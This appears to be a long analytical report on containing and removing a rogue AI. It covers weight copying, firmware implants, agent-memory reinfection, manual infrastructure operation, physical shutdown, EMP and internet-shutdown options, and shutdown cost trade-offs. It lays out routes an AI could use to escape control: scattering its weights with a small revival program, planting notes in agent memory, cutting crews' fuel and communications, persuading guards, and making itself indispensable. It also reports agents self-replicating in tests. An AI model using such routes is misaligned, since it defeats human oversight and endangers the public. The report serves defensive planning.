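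| 1 trillion | 1 TB | 31,000 | 13 | 13 minutes | 22 hours |
| 122 billion | 122 GB | 3,800 | 2 | 1.6 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| 27 billion | 27 GB | 840 | 1 | 22 seconds | 36 minutes |

An implant in firmware could therefore give the AI a way back into the machine, but it couldn't store the model itself. To run there again, the AI would need a copy of its weights somewhere else and a connection to transfer them. In a data centre, the transfer could take only minutes, leaving defenders little time to notice it. If they keep the machine offline, the implant can't fetch the weights.

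Storing a copy is much easier than running one. An ordinary disk can hold 1 TB, and an AI might leave copies in rented storage or an organisation's backups, where defenders could miss them. The problem is worst with models that anyone can download. In some of Palisade's runs, the agents downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face on their own initiative instead of copying them from the first machine. Even if defenders cleaned every hacked server, the same model would still be on public websites and thousands of private disks.

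A small model could also stay on a weaker machine, keep looking for a way into better hardware, and then bring in a larger model. Qwen3.6-27B needs a single graphics processor, which costs $1–2 an hour to rent, and Air and colleagues say the best home computers can run models of its size. But it succeeded in only a third of its attempts against easy, undefended targets, and its files would sit on an ordinary disk that a reimage wipes. If the goal were only to keep access, a few kilobytes of conventional malware would be easier to hide. The handful of footholds likely to survive a 99% clean-up would therefore matter mostly as ways back in.

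### Firmware flaws found with AI

To gain a foothold in firmware, an AI would first have to find flaws there, and AI already helps people do this. In *Analyzing open-source bootloaders* (2025), Microsoft said its Security Copilot tool had helped its researchers find previously unknown flaws in three widely used programs that start computers and smaller devices. METR lists finding flaws among the tasks in which agents can do work that would take human experts days or weeks. OpenAI's agents found several new flaws in Artifactory during the events of May to July, though Artifactory is ordinary server software rather than firmware.

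After finding a flaw, an attacker also has to adapt the implant to each model of motherboard. Agents do best when checking their progress is easy, but an AI without physical access to a board can't easily restart it after a failed attempt. It might practise on a simulated board or on hacked machines it doesn't need. AI-assisted discovery could still favour attackers for a while, because firmware fixes take months to reach owners, however quickly flaws are found.

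No AI agent is publicly known to have left an implant in firmware. The footholds OpenAI describes were accounts, add-on programs, stolen keys and temporary workloads on its servers. These all sit above the firmware, and the agents didn't need anything deeper.

### Cleaning up an AI agent system

Defenders may also have to clean systems in which an AI agent has a legitimate job. Suppose a company's AI assistant has been sending contracts to an outsider. The company deletes the model and installs a clean copy, but the assistant's notes from earlier tasks remain, including an instruction to send all new contracts to an outside address for review. The clean model reads the instruction and starts sending contracts again.

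An agent system is more than its model. It also includes the memory it keeps, the tools and instruction files it uses, the passwords and keys that let it act, and the software that connects them. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that replacing only the model leaves a malicious tool in place, and that deleting a malicious email doesn't undo what an agent has already saved from it. To clean such a system, defenders have to do several things:

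- reinstall the model from a trusted copy
- erase its memory or restore it from before the compromise
- reinstall its tools and instruction files from trusted copies
- change every password and key it could use
- check any storage or messages it shared with other agents.

The last of these mattered in OpenAI's case, where the 19 July agents got back in using material that other agents had left in shared storage.

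Agents that exchange messages can also reinfect one another. Matsuoka illustrates this with invented numbers for two kinds of agent. An infected agent passes the malicious instructions to fewer than one other agent of its own kind on average, so the infection would die out among either kind alone. But each kind also infects the other, so the total number of infected agents grows by about 9% each round. If the company isolates the agents from outside messages and restricts what they can save, the number instead falls by 62% each round. Matsuoka found no public case, up to early August 2026, of the full attack he describes, in which hidden instructions spread through many agents and later trigger widespread destruction.

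An agent's memory is the hardest part to restore because nobody else has a correct copy of what it learned on the job, whereas defenders can compare its tools and weights with the maker's copies. A malicious note can be an ordinary sentence that a virus scanner is unlikely to flag. The safe course is to erase everything the agent saved since the compromise began, but the company may lose months of useful notes.

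## Running industrial systems by hand and in isolation

Defenders can sometimes retake a plant from an intruder by running it by hand, before they have cleaned any computers. In 2015, Ukrainian engineers restored electricity this way within six hours of a cyberattack, though their companies still lacked remote control more than two months later. An AI that seized infrastructure would gain much less from it if people could keep running it by hand for long enough.

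### How a plant works without its control room

An operator in a distant control room normally opens or closes a substation's circuit breakers, which are large switches, by clicking on a screen. The command travels over a network to an industrial controller in the substation, which moves the breaker. If an intruder has taken over the control room's computers, a technician can drive to the substation, switch the breaker from remote to local control, and work it from a panel or with a handle. The intruder's commands then have no effect on that breaker.

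Many older plants have similar local controls. A pump may have its own start button and a valve its own handwheel, and a mechanical gauge shows the pressure even when the screen is wrong. Some protection is purely mechanical. A relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure overcomes its spring, and software cannot keep it shut. But newer plants often use digital devices for protection, and an intruder may be able to reach those.

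Manual operation means people do the control system's work, reading the gauges and moving the valves and switches themselves. Islanded operation means a plant or part of a power grid runs while cut off from outside networks or from the wider grid. Either can happen without the other. A factory that has disconnected from the internet and runs on its own generator is islanded, even if its machines are fully automatic. The Ukrainian crews operated their substations by hand while still connected to the national grid.

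Cutting a plant off from outside networks stops an intruder from sending new commands, but an implant already inside could still act on a timer. Running the plant by hand protects against that, provided the crew has disconnected the compromised controllers, but it takes far more people.

### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders took control of the cursors on operators' screens at a Ukrainian electricity distributor and opened breakers. They attacked three distributors within 30 minutes. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. The US government later blamed Russian state hackers.

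Accounts differ on how many substations the intruders switched off. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) gives more than 50. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the SANS Institute, gives at least 27 and calls that figure probably too low. One of the three companies had reported that 30 of its own substations were switched off, so the higher figure is easier to believe.

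The intruders had also prepared to slow the repairs. They wiped computers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls. The substations used serial-to-Ethernet converters, small devices that let the control room's network communicate with older equipment. The intruders corrupted the converters' firmware, so the operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even if they had recovered their computers.

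The companies took their control systems offline and sent engineers to the substations to work the breakers by hand. One company's substations were off for three hours, and all the power was back within six.

The control systems took much longer to recover. Dale Peterson (2016), an industrial security specialist, explains that the corrupted firmware had overwritten the function that accepts new firmware. The companies therefore couldn't reinstall the converters' firmware in the usual way and probably had to replace the converters. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the companies were still running the substations by hand more than two months after the attack.

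The intruders also lost their own remote access to the breakers when they destroyed the converters, so continued access to the control-room computers would have been of little use to them. To keep control, they would have had to leave the converters working, and even then the engineers could have switched the breakers to local control. E-ISAC and SANS rate the impact on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and affected a small share of the country's customers.

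### Norsk Hydro's plants

Ransomware hit Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with plants in many countries, on the night of 18 March 2019. The company isolated its plants from one another and switched to manual work where it could. How well that worked depended on what each plant made. BTW Media compiled the following summary from Hydro's updates.

| Business area | Production after the attack |
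|---|---|
| Energy | Normal |
| Bauxite and alumina | Normal |
| Primary metal (the smelters) | Continued, with more manual work |
| Rolled products | Continued, with more manual work |
| Extruded products | About 50% on 21 and 22 March, and 70–80% in most units by 26 March |

Norsk Hydro had a strong reason to keep its smelters running, because the molten metal in a smelter can solidify if the power is off for more than a few hours. BusinessLIVE's *Aluminium producer Norsk Hydro shuts several plants after cyberattack* (2019) reports that staff ran smelters in Norway, Qatar and Brazil by hand. The company shut several of its extrusion plants, which press aluminium into parts for carmakers and builders. Some were not set up to run by hand. Extrusion plants also make many different parts to order, so without the order system their staff would have had trouble knowing what to produce.

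Hydro estimated the cost for the first half of 2019 at 550 to 650 million Norwegian kroner, or roughly $70 million. It said the extrusion business had the largest losses. The other businesses came close to normal output only through laborious workarounds.

Manual work gave Hydro time to clean up. The company checked every PC and server and rebuilt the encrypted ones from backups. But the attackers were criminals who wanted a ransom, and nobody is known to have attacked the plants again while staff were running them by hand.

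### Polish energy sites, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. A month later, CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident-response teams, published its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, which concludes that a single group carried out all the attacks and that its only aim was destruction.

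The intruders attacked the substation that connects each farm to the grid. They loaded corrupted firmware onto the most common type of controller, which made it restart endlessly, and deleted the files on another type. In two cases they disabled protection relays, devices that detect electrical faults and disconnect the equipment. They also wiped some of the computers that display a substation's condition, and changed the settings of communication devices so the owners couldn't reach them.

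The regional grid company could no longer monitor or control the farms, but they kept generating electricity because the damaged controllers only carried readings and commands between the farms and the company. Nobody had to run the farms by hand, which was fortunate because their substations normally have no staff. At the large heating plant, security software blocked the destructive malware.

CERT Polska says the intruders had access to the farms that might have let them interrupt generation. Losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. The attack is therefore good evidence that local automatic control can keep working after remote control is lost, but weak evidence about what would happen if an intruder reached the turbines' own controllers or attacked a much larger share of the supply.

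At a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, the intruders did stop production. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, from August 2026, reports that the intruders put the plant's controllers into stop mode at about 7 a.m. and set a password to keep the staff out. The steam turbine and the water treatment stopped. About half an hour later, the operators began resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading their programs from backups. Customers did not lose heat or electricity.

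The intruders stayed in the plant's network until about 10:10, while the operators worked. The operators did not know this. Maintenance was under way, and the plant's management first assumed that a contractor had made a mistake. The intruders could perhaps have stopped the turbine again, but CERT Polska describes no second shutdown. Before leaving, they wrecked the controller through which they had entered, and so gave up their own access, as the Ukrainian intruders had. The repair was quick, but the factory resets erased the controllers' logs, and investigators needed more than three months to reconstruct the attack.

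### Restarting a grid under attack

A wider blackout is harder to reverse than the one in Ukraine, where the rest of the grid still had power. Most large power stations need electricity to run the pumps and fans they use to start. After a total blackout, operators must do what engineers call a black start, in which they begin with a generator that can start by itself, use it to power a line to the next station, and repeat the process from there. They also have to reconnect customers in small blocks, because too much demand at once would overload the few generators running and shut them down again.

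DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up a programme called RADICS in 2016 to develop tools for a black start during a cyberattack. It aimed to restore electricity within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider. DARPA tested the tools on Plum Island, a federal research site off Long Island, where it could run live 13.2-kilovolt lines cut off from the wider grid.

The exercise, held on 1–7 November 2018, simulated a national blackout that had lasted for weeks. According to CyberScoop, two mock utilities used a generator to restart the system substation by substation and then tried to synchronise their grids, while the organisers kept attacking. One attack during the week opened the breakers in all seven low-voltage substations, and the crews had to start again from nothing (Newman 2018).

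A persistent intruder could stop crews from ever finishing a grid restart, for example by tripping the grid every 12 hours when a restart takes 24. Crews can prevent this by switching each breaker to local control as soon as they restore it, so that the intruder can't reopen it remotely. But someone then has to go to every substation, and go back whenever a breaker there needs to be opened or closed.

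False readings were another problem. Walter Weiss, who ran the programme, said in an article by DARPA (2021) that a cyberattack can "make the grid not tell you the truth". If a screen wrongly shows that a substation has power, nobody sends a crew there. The programme's tools therefore included independent ways to check the state of the grid. According to T&D World, an association of rural electricity cooperatives tested a system that combined its own sensors with network monitoring and was meant to work while the grid and its usual communications were down.

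The exercises also exposed weaknesses in the tools. In the Information Trust Institute's *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration*, Tim Yardley of the University of Illinois, who helped build the test site, says some tools relied on assumptions that probably wouldn't hold in a real emergency. That is a good reason to test them outdoors on live equipment, but the equipment in these exercises was small. *DARPA Mimics Power Grid Cyber Attack Through ‘Black Start’ Exercise* (Edwards, 2018) reports at least 100 participants, or about 14 for each of the seven substations. A utility with thousands of substations could not staff a real restart at that ratio. It is also unknown whether seven days is realistic, because no country has yet had to restart several utilities after a cyberattack without power, phones or the internet.

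### Current advice on operating in isolation

In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, which asks operators of critical infrastructure to prepare for a conflict in which intruders may already be inside their systems and phones, the internet and suppliers may be unavailable. TechInformed describes its two aims as isolation (disconnecting from outside parties while continuing to provide the service) and recovery (restoring compromised systems while still isolated). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, operators should also rehearse replacing components and switching to manual operation in case isolation fails.

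In July, CISA, the FBI, Australia's cyber security agency and other partners published more detailed guidance (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). Under this guidance, an operator first identifies the smallest set of systems that can deliver the essential service. The operator then asks hospitals, military bases and other critical customers how much they need, for example in megawatts or gallons of water a day. Next it maps every connection to the essential systems, builds points where staff can cut those connections, and tests the whole plan.

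The guidance gives the example of a fictional electricity company that cuts itself off in stages as the threat grows. The company first blocks remote access by staff at home, then remote access from its own offices. It then separates the office network from the industrial one, drops the less important links to other companies, and finally isolates the essential systems completely.

Isolation is difficult because plants often depend on office systems in ways nobody has noticed. The industrial computers may get their logins, clock or backups from the office network, and fail some time after staff disconnect that network. The agencies therefore recommend testing the isolation of all the essential systems together, because testing only one may miss some dependencies. They also recommend keeping a printed copy of the plan.

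Isolation creates risks because disconnected systems miss security updates and staff have to bring in files on portable drives, which can carry malware. The agencies also accept that some operators can't physically isolate their systems. For example, a water company with hundreds of scattered sites may only be able to link them through a phone company's network. The agencies advise such operators to encrypt these links and be ready to rebuild their essential systems quickly.

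### What limits manual work

Staffing is probably the tightest limit. Keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. At that rate, 50 substations would need 210 people and 5,000 would need 21,000. Crews that drive between substations can cover more, but they respond more slowly. In Ukraine, three companies had to cover perhaps 50 substations. If an AI attacked every distributor in a country, none could lend crews to the others.

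Those people also need skills that automation has made rare. The BBC reported in 2019 that retired workers had returned to some of Hydro's plants to help run them the old way. That may not be possible in 20 years, when few people will remember how the plants ran without computers.

Some processes are too fast to control by hand. A relay has to detect a short circuit and open a breaker within about a tenth of a second. The inverters on a solar farm switch thousands of times a second, so if malware disables them, staff can't do the switching themselves. Other processes are slow enough but too complicated, because staff would have to adjust hundreds of valves together. Operators can usually shut such a plant down safely by hand, but they can't keep it producing.

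Manual controls cost money to install and maintain, so owners of newer plants may leave them out. Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2016 that many American power companies lacked the manual backup that had helped the Ukrainians, so they might find it harder to restore power. More automation since then has probably made the problem worse.

Crews also rely on communications and fuel. A technician who closes a breaker at the wrong moment can overload a line, so dispatchers have to coordinate the work, usually by phone or radio. Mobile networks need electricity, and their backup batteries often last only hours. Fuel runs out later, but 100 pumping stations each burning 200 litres of diesel an hour would need 480,000 litres a day, or 16 tanker loads of 30,000 litres. The July guidance warns that operators will compete for fuel, chemicals and repair firms in a crisis.

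The Ukrainian companies operated manually for more than two months, but they could get help from the rest of the country. Over a longer period, tired crews make more mistakes and postpone maintenance.

### When one disruption could be decisive

For an AI that wanted one decisive disruption, these limits matter more than whether its malware survived. Suppose it ruined the 100,000 industrial controllers in the earlier example, where replacing the 25,000 most important took six months and replacing them all took 21. If crews could run the most important sites by hand for only two months, those sites would be out of service for up to four months while they waited for new controllers. If crews could keep going for six months, the attack would still be expensive and exhausting, but hospitals would continue to get water and power.

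A city can live for months with rationed electricity and lower water pressure, so defenders can partly make up for the limits of manual operation by supplying less.

An AI that understood what crews need to run equipment by hand would attack those things as well as the controllers. It might disable the mobile networks or the systems that schedule fuel deliveries within the same hour. E-ISAC and SANS describe the attack on three Ukrainian companies as highly coordinated, but it left mobile phones, roads and fuel supplies working. An attack on several of these at once would be much harder to prepare without discovery, and nobody has tested how long manual operation would last under it.

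Mechanical protection is most valuable against attacks meant to break equipment, because a crew cannot run a wrecked turbine. It can limit the damage even when an intruder controls every computer in the plant.

An AI that wanted to hold infrastructure, for leverage or production, would be in a weaker position, because it would have to keep the equipment working, and the crews could then use it too. Its best targets would be plants that can't run without their computers. Defenders there would have to either leave the AI in control or lose the service by isolating or shutting down the plant.

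## Defenders' physical control of the machines

People can take back a computer by going to where it is, much as the Ukrainian engineers took back their substations. They can cut its power, pull out its network cables, remove its chips and guard the building. An AI that acts only through software can change what a machine does while the machine has power, but it can't plug the machine back in. If it locks an electronic door, people can break the door down.

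Physical control gives defenders an advantage that doesn't depend on their skill with computers. They have to know roughly where in a server an implant sits to remove it by reimaging or reflashing, but they can stop an AI from using the server by unplugging it, which only requires knowing where the server is. Unplugging works equally well against code on the disk, in the boot firmware or in the BMC, even if the AI is much more intelligent than the defenders.

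Physical control gives defenders an advantage only if they can find the machines, reach them legally and in time, and accept the loss of whatever else those machines do. The advantage also depends on no person or robot stopping them.

### Finding the machines

How hard it is to find a rogue AI depends mostly on where it runs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) examines what governments would need for an emergency shutdown. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They consider a shutdown fairly straightforward if the AI has spread only to a few data centres, but if many copies run on personal computers or a botnet, they write that finding them could be "very difficult or effectively impossible". METR's earlier analysis, from 2024,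 was also pessimistic. It found no decisive barrier to rogue replication, and a reliable way to find and switch off the machines would be such a barrier.

Large models are easier to find because they need so much hardware. A big data centre's owner, electricity supplier and chip suppliers all know where it is. But defenders may have to visit many data centres. Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several.

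A large model would also run badly on scattered home computers. A running copy of a 1 TB model would need at least 42 computers with 24 GB graphics cards. If each was switched on 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 42 would be on at once only about 1% of the time. If the AI put each piece of the model on three computers, every piece would be available about 96% of the time. If defenders then unplugged half of the 126 computers at random, that would fall to about 0.05%. The AI could move the lost pieces to other computers, but the copy would always be slow, because its parts would have to exchange data over home internet connections.

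Small models don't have this weakness because each copy can run on one machine. Qwen3.6-27B, used in Palisade's test, fits on a single good home computer. If defenders unplugged half the machines, the copies on the other half would keep running.

Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing an AI's copies through their internet addresses or patterns in the text they write. They also want cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms to check that their customers are real people, which would make it harder for an AI to earn money and rent computers. These methods work best against active copies, because an inactive copy leaves few traces, though it also does no harm while inactive.

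Barnett and colleagues judge that governments are technically ready to track shipments of AI chips and inspect data centres. There are no working prototypes, however, for chips that report their own location or for monitoring consumer hardware. Even with a complete list of data centres, defenders would also need to know what each machine is running. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI overlooked a model that was still running on its own computers.

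### Borders and speed

A company can switch off its own servers whenever it likes, but a government needs legal authority to switch off someone else's, and another government's help if they are abroad. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, concludes that no country could manage a major incident with widely distributed copies of the AI without getting other countries' cooperation or violating their sovereignty.

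Forcing a shutdown abroad could be very hard. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* discusses a proposal that rival states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter attempts at AI dominance, and argues that the threat isn't credible. That argument is about projects that governments want to protect, whereas a government that had lost control of an AI on its own territory might welcome help. A government that was benefiting from the AI might refuse, as more than a dozen governments do in *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*.

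Defenders also have to act before the AI moves. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", the period in which a capable AI has escaped human control but hasn't yet set up spare copies elsewhere. This window could be very short, because copying a large model over a fast data-centre link takes only minutes, and officials might need longer than that to arrange a call. But the AI would also need suitable hardware to run the copy, and finding it could take much longer.

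Making decisions in advance would save some of this time. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures. For example, a data centre could authorise the engineer on duty to cut the power after a particular alarm without asking anyone first.

### Human helpers and robots

An AI without a body can still get people to act for it. *Memetic Judo #2* answers the claim that such an AI is harmless by pointing out that a dictator couldn't invade a country alone either. The comparison is good, and it shows that the AI would need helpers like a dictator's soldiers, who obey even when their orders are public. An AI that relies on deception or bribery could lose its helpers if they learned whom they were working for or were arrested.

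Some of the AI's helpers would stay with it. A company might protect a profitable server farm, and a government might post soldiers around a data centre that gave it a military advantage. Even if the defenders knew where to cut the power, they would then have to get past an armed opponent to do it.

Robots could guard a building and plug machines back in without human help. RAND has warned that advances in robotics and AI together could increase the risks to national security. Gruetzemacher proposes that autonomous robots should stop working unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from equipment that people control. The robot's hardware would enforce this, so that an AI couldn't override it with software. This would help only if the makers built it in before the crisis and the AI couldn't get the codes.

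### Containment and neutralization

Switching off a machine doesn't remove an implant in its firmware, which will run again when the power returns, or erase any AI weights on its disk. Gruetzemacher therefore distinguishes containment, which stops the AI from operating freely, from neutralization, which removes the threat so that people can safely lift the restrictions.

His framework covers incidents in which no one controls the AI systems and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If regaining control would be impossible, no response plan can help, so he recommends preparations that would make such a situation recoverable. If regaining control would be extremely costly, the response depends on whether the AI is working against people.

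Against a hostile AI, defenders escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. In an accident, such as trading programs reacting to one another faster than people can intervene, they can use circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that allow a quick restart. Stock exchanges already halt trading this way when prices fall too fast. Gruetzemacher says a compromised circuit breaker should leave the system disconnected.

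Containment works by denying the AI what it needs to operate. Gruetzemacher lists five such dependencies: data centres, networks, robots, production, and electricity. He sorts the responses into three classes by how much disruption they cause.

| Class | When it is justified | Against a hostile AI | In an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The incident doesn't merit serious limits on infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, up to a whole data centre | Automatic kill switches, human approval at set points |
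| 1 | The incident merits serious limits on infrastructure | Shut down networks and groups of data centres, disable robots | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks |
| 2 | The incident merits a widespread emergency shutdown | Shut down power and production, and accept catastrophic harm to prevent something worse | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

He argues that defenders should move up a class when the incident's damage is roughly as large as the damage the stronger response would do. A Class 2 response would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water, so he would require very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level. He admits that such evidence may not arrive quickly. His framework doesn't cover how to detect or verify an incident, which is a large gap because the decision to escalate depends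 on both.

If defenders lift containment before neutralizing the AI, they face roughly the original threat again. Suppose a government disconnects a country's networks for a week and then reconnects them without cleaning the machines. The copies of the AI start communicating again. The country has lost a week of network access, and the AI may have learned how the government responds.

A hostile AI could also prepare for this. In Gruetzemacher's example, it splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves a small program that follows the news. When reports suggest the restrictions are ending, the program reassembles the AI and starts it with instructions the AI wrote beforehand. He acknowledges a model spread out like this might need too much computation and run too slowly.

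Storing the pieces would be much easier than running them. If the AI kept ten copies of each of the 42 pieces on 420 home computers, and defenders wiped half of the computers at random, a complete set would survive with a probability of about 96%. Wiping nine-tenths would almost certainly destroy the set, but if the AI had instead kept 100 copies of each piece on 4,200 computers, the probability of a complete set surviving that loss would be about 99.9%. The weak point is the small program, which has to survive somewhere and be able to find the pieces. Defenders who found it might be able to find the pieces too.

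Neutralization would therefore be slow, and people would face pressure to restore services before it was finished. They could avoid this by keeping some restrictions indefinitely, for example by restoring power but not the networks. Gruetzemacher says that replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone, but he thinks people are unlikely to choose this unless the incident had already done nearly existential damage.

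He is probably right that they would avoid it, given how long it takes to replace equipment across even one sector. But he may be too confident in the result, because people would want their old data back, and a backup disk could hold a piece of the AI's weights or an infected program.

### Electromagnetic pulse, internet shutdown and defensive AI

If defenders can't find the machines, they might try to disable everything at once. RAND's Michael Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

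Defenders could try to disable the machines by exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would create an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that produces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At its strongest, the pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna 1 cm long. But a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centres may be similarly shielded.

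The strongest part of each explosion's pulse also covers only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out in time because the atmosphere needs to recover after each one.

He thinks the option makes sense only if several unlikely conditions hold:

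- The pulse damages enough of the equipment the AI needs.
- The United States has enough suitable weapons and can deliver them.
- The attack harms the AI more than it harms people's ability to fight it.
- Other nuclear powers don't mistake the attack for the start of a war.

The condition about relative harm is especially doubtful, because an AI with shielded robots and stored copies might recover while people were left without the electricity and communications they needed to stop it.

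Defenders could also try to shut down the internet by attacking the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, operate its 13 main servers. If all 13 stopped, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, when stored copies of the addresses expired. But the system exists for human convenience, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

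The large companies that carry traffic between networks could instead stop announcing their routes, which would make most of the internet unreachable. Many of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up its own routes through smaller networks.

Defenders could also physically disconnect the internet's main exchange points and undersea cables. More than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables are in use or planned, but traffic is concentrated, and Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the most important groups of cables would probably disrupt most of it. He doesn't think anyone could disconnect the whole internet quickly enough, because satellites and private links would remain. Any of these shutdowns would contain the AI without removing it, and people would then have to coordinate the clean-up without the internet.

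The remaining option is to release other AI programs against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread through computers and use up the processing power it needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, but they are still highly speculative. A hunter could run on whole data centres, whereas the rogue AI might have only stolen computers. But a hunter under tight human control might be too limited to win, and one with more freedom could become a second rogue AI.

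Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, thinks these programs would be more useful for neutralization, because they don't immediately cut the AI off from what it needs. By then, the rogue AI would be confined, and defenders would have more time to check what the hunter was doing.

Vermeer is pessimistic about countering an AI that has already spread around the world or soon will. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and says they would probably be better where defenders can identify specific targets. His paper is therefore strong evidence against relying on a global off switch, but not against unplugging machines that defenders have found.

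### Safeguards built on physical limits

Defenders could also prepare systems in advance so that an AI can't take away their physical control. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* (2025), Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater propose basing safeguards on limits that even a superintelligence couldn't overcome, drawn from computational complexity (how much calculation a problem requires), information theory, and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world. For example, a program can't turn a handwheel that has no motor, however intelligent the program is.

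Gruetzemacher wants people to be able to shut down any large power plant or grid physically, through controls that a cyberattack can't bypass. Restarting it would require two people to prove their identities in person. An AI would then have to rely more on methods that might fail, such as persuading people.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND proposal, objects that human attackers have already defeated many of the suggested safeguards. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached computers that had no internet connection. Attackers can also trick people into revealing a password or carrying a device into a shielded room. The commentary adds that years of testing and improvement would be too slow if AI advanced quickly, and that there are far too many dangerous systems to protect. It still supports trying, because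 successful safeguards would work against any AI, whoever built or released it.

The commentary is more favourable to requiring several people to act together, though it leaves open how well this would work. If an AI had a 10% chance of persuading each of three guards, independently, it would have only a 0.1% chance of persuading all three. But if it could try this at 1,000 sites, it would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at one or more. The real risk could be higher, because a lie that convinces one guard may convince the others.

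The Stuxnet malware crossed into an isolated network. That is a better objection to safeguards meant to keep an AI out than to manual power switches, which still work after malware gets in. If any one of three engineers can use the switch alone, the AI has to stop all three to prevent a shutdown. But it could also trick one of them into an unnecessary shutdown, which might be the disruption it wanted.

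### When defenders depend on the machines

Even defenders who can find and reach every machine may hesitate to switch them off. Gruetzemacher's rule for escalation compares damage with damage, and a simple formula can add uncertainty to it. A shutdown is worthwhile if

p × e × D > C.

Here p is the probability that the AI is a threat, D is the damage it would do if people left it running, e is the share of that damage the shutdown would prevent, and C is the loss the shutdown itself would cause. The table uses invented numbers, with D set at 100.

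| Situation | C | e | Certainty needed before a shutdown is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few data centres, and other services can move elsewhere | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| A few data centres that hospitals and banks depend on | 60 | 100% | 60% |
| Scattered copies, half of which the shutdown would miss | 10 | 50% | 20% |
| Scattered copies on machines that people depend on | 60 | 50% | Never worthwhile |

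Physical control is decisive in the first situation, where defenders can act on a suspicion. In the second, a shutdown would still work, but the losses it would cause give defenders a reason to wait for proof. The AI may spread while they wait, which can make the shutdown less effective. Defenders who began with only a few data centres to deal with could then end up in the last situation, even if the AI never blocked an attempt to unplug it.

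An AI could protect itself by becoming useful. In AI 2027, Agent-5 is already advising the government, and much of the economy is coming to rely on it, at a point when people could probably still shut it down. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise faced a related problem when deciding what to switch off.

Defenders can reduce this dependence before a crisis. If hospitals have spare computing capacity elsewhere and crews can run the water supply by hand, C falls and officials can act on weaker evidence. Gruetzemacher recommends starting with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He also expects such preparations to deter a hostile AI by making the threat of a shutdown more credible.

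The deterrent might not work on an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon. Gruetzemacher notes that such an AI might take large risks because it would have little to lose. It might also stay hidden until people depended on it again.
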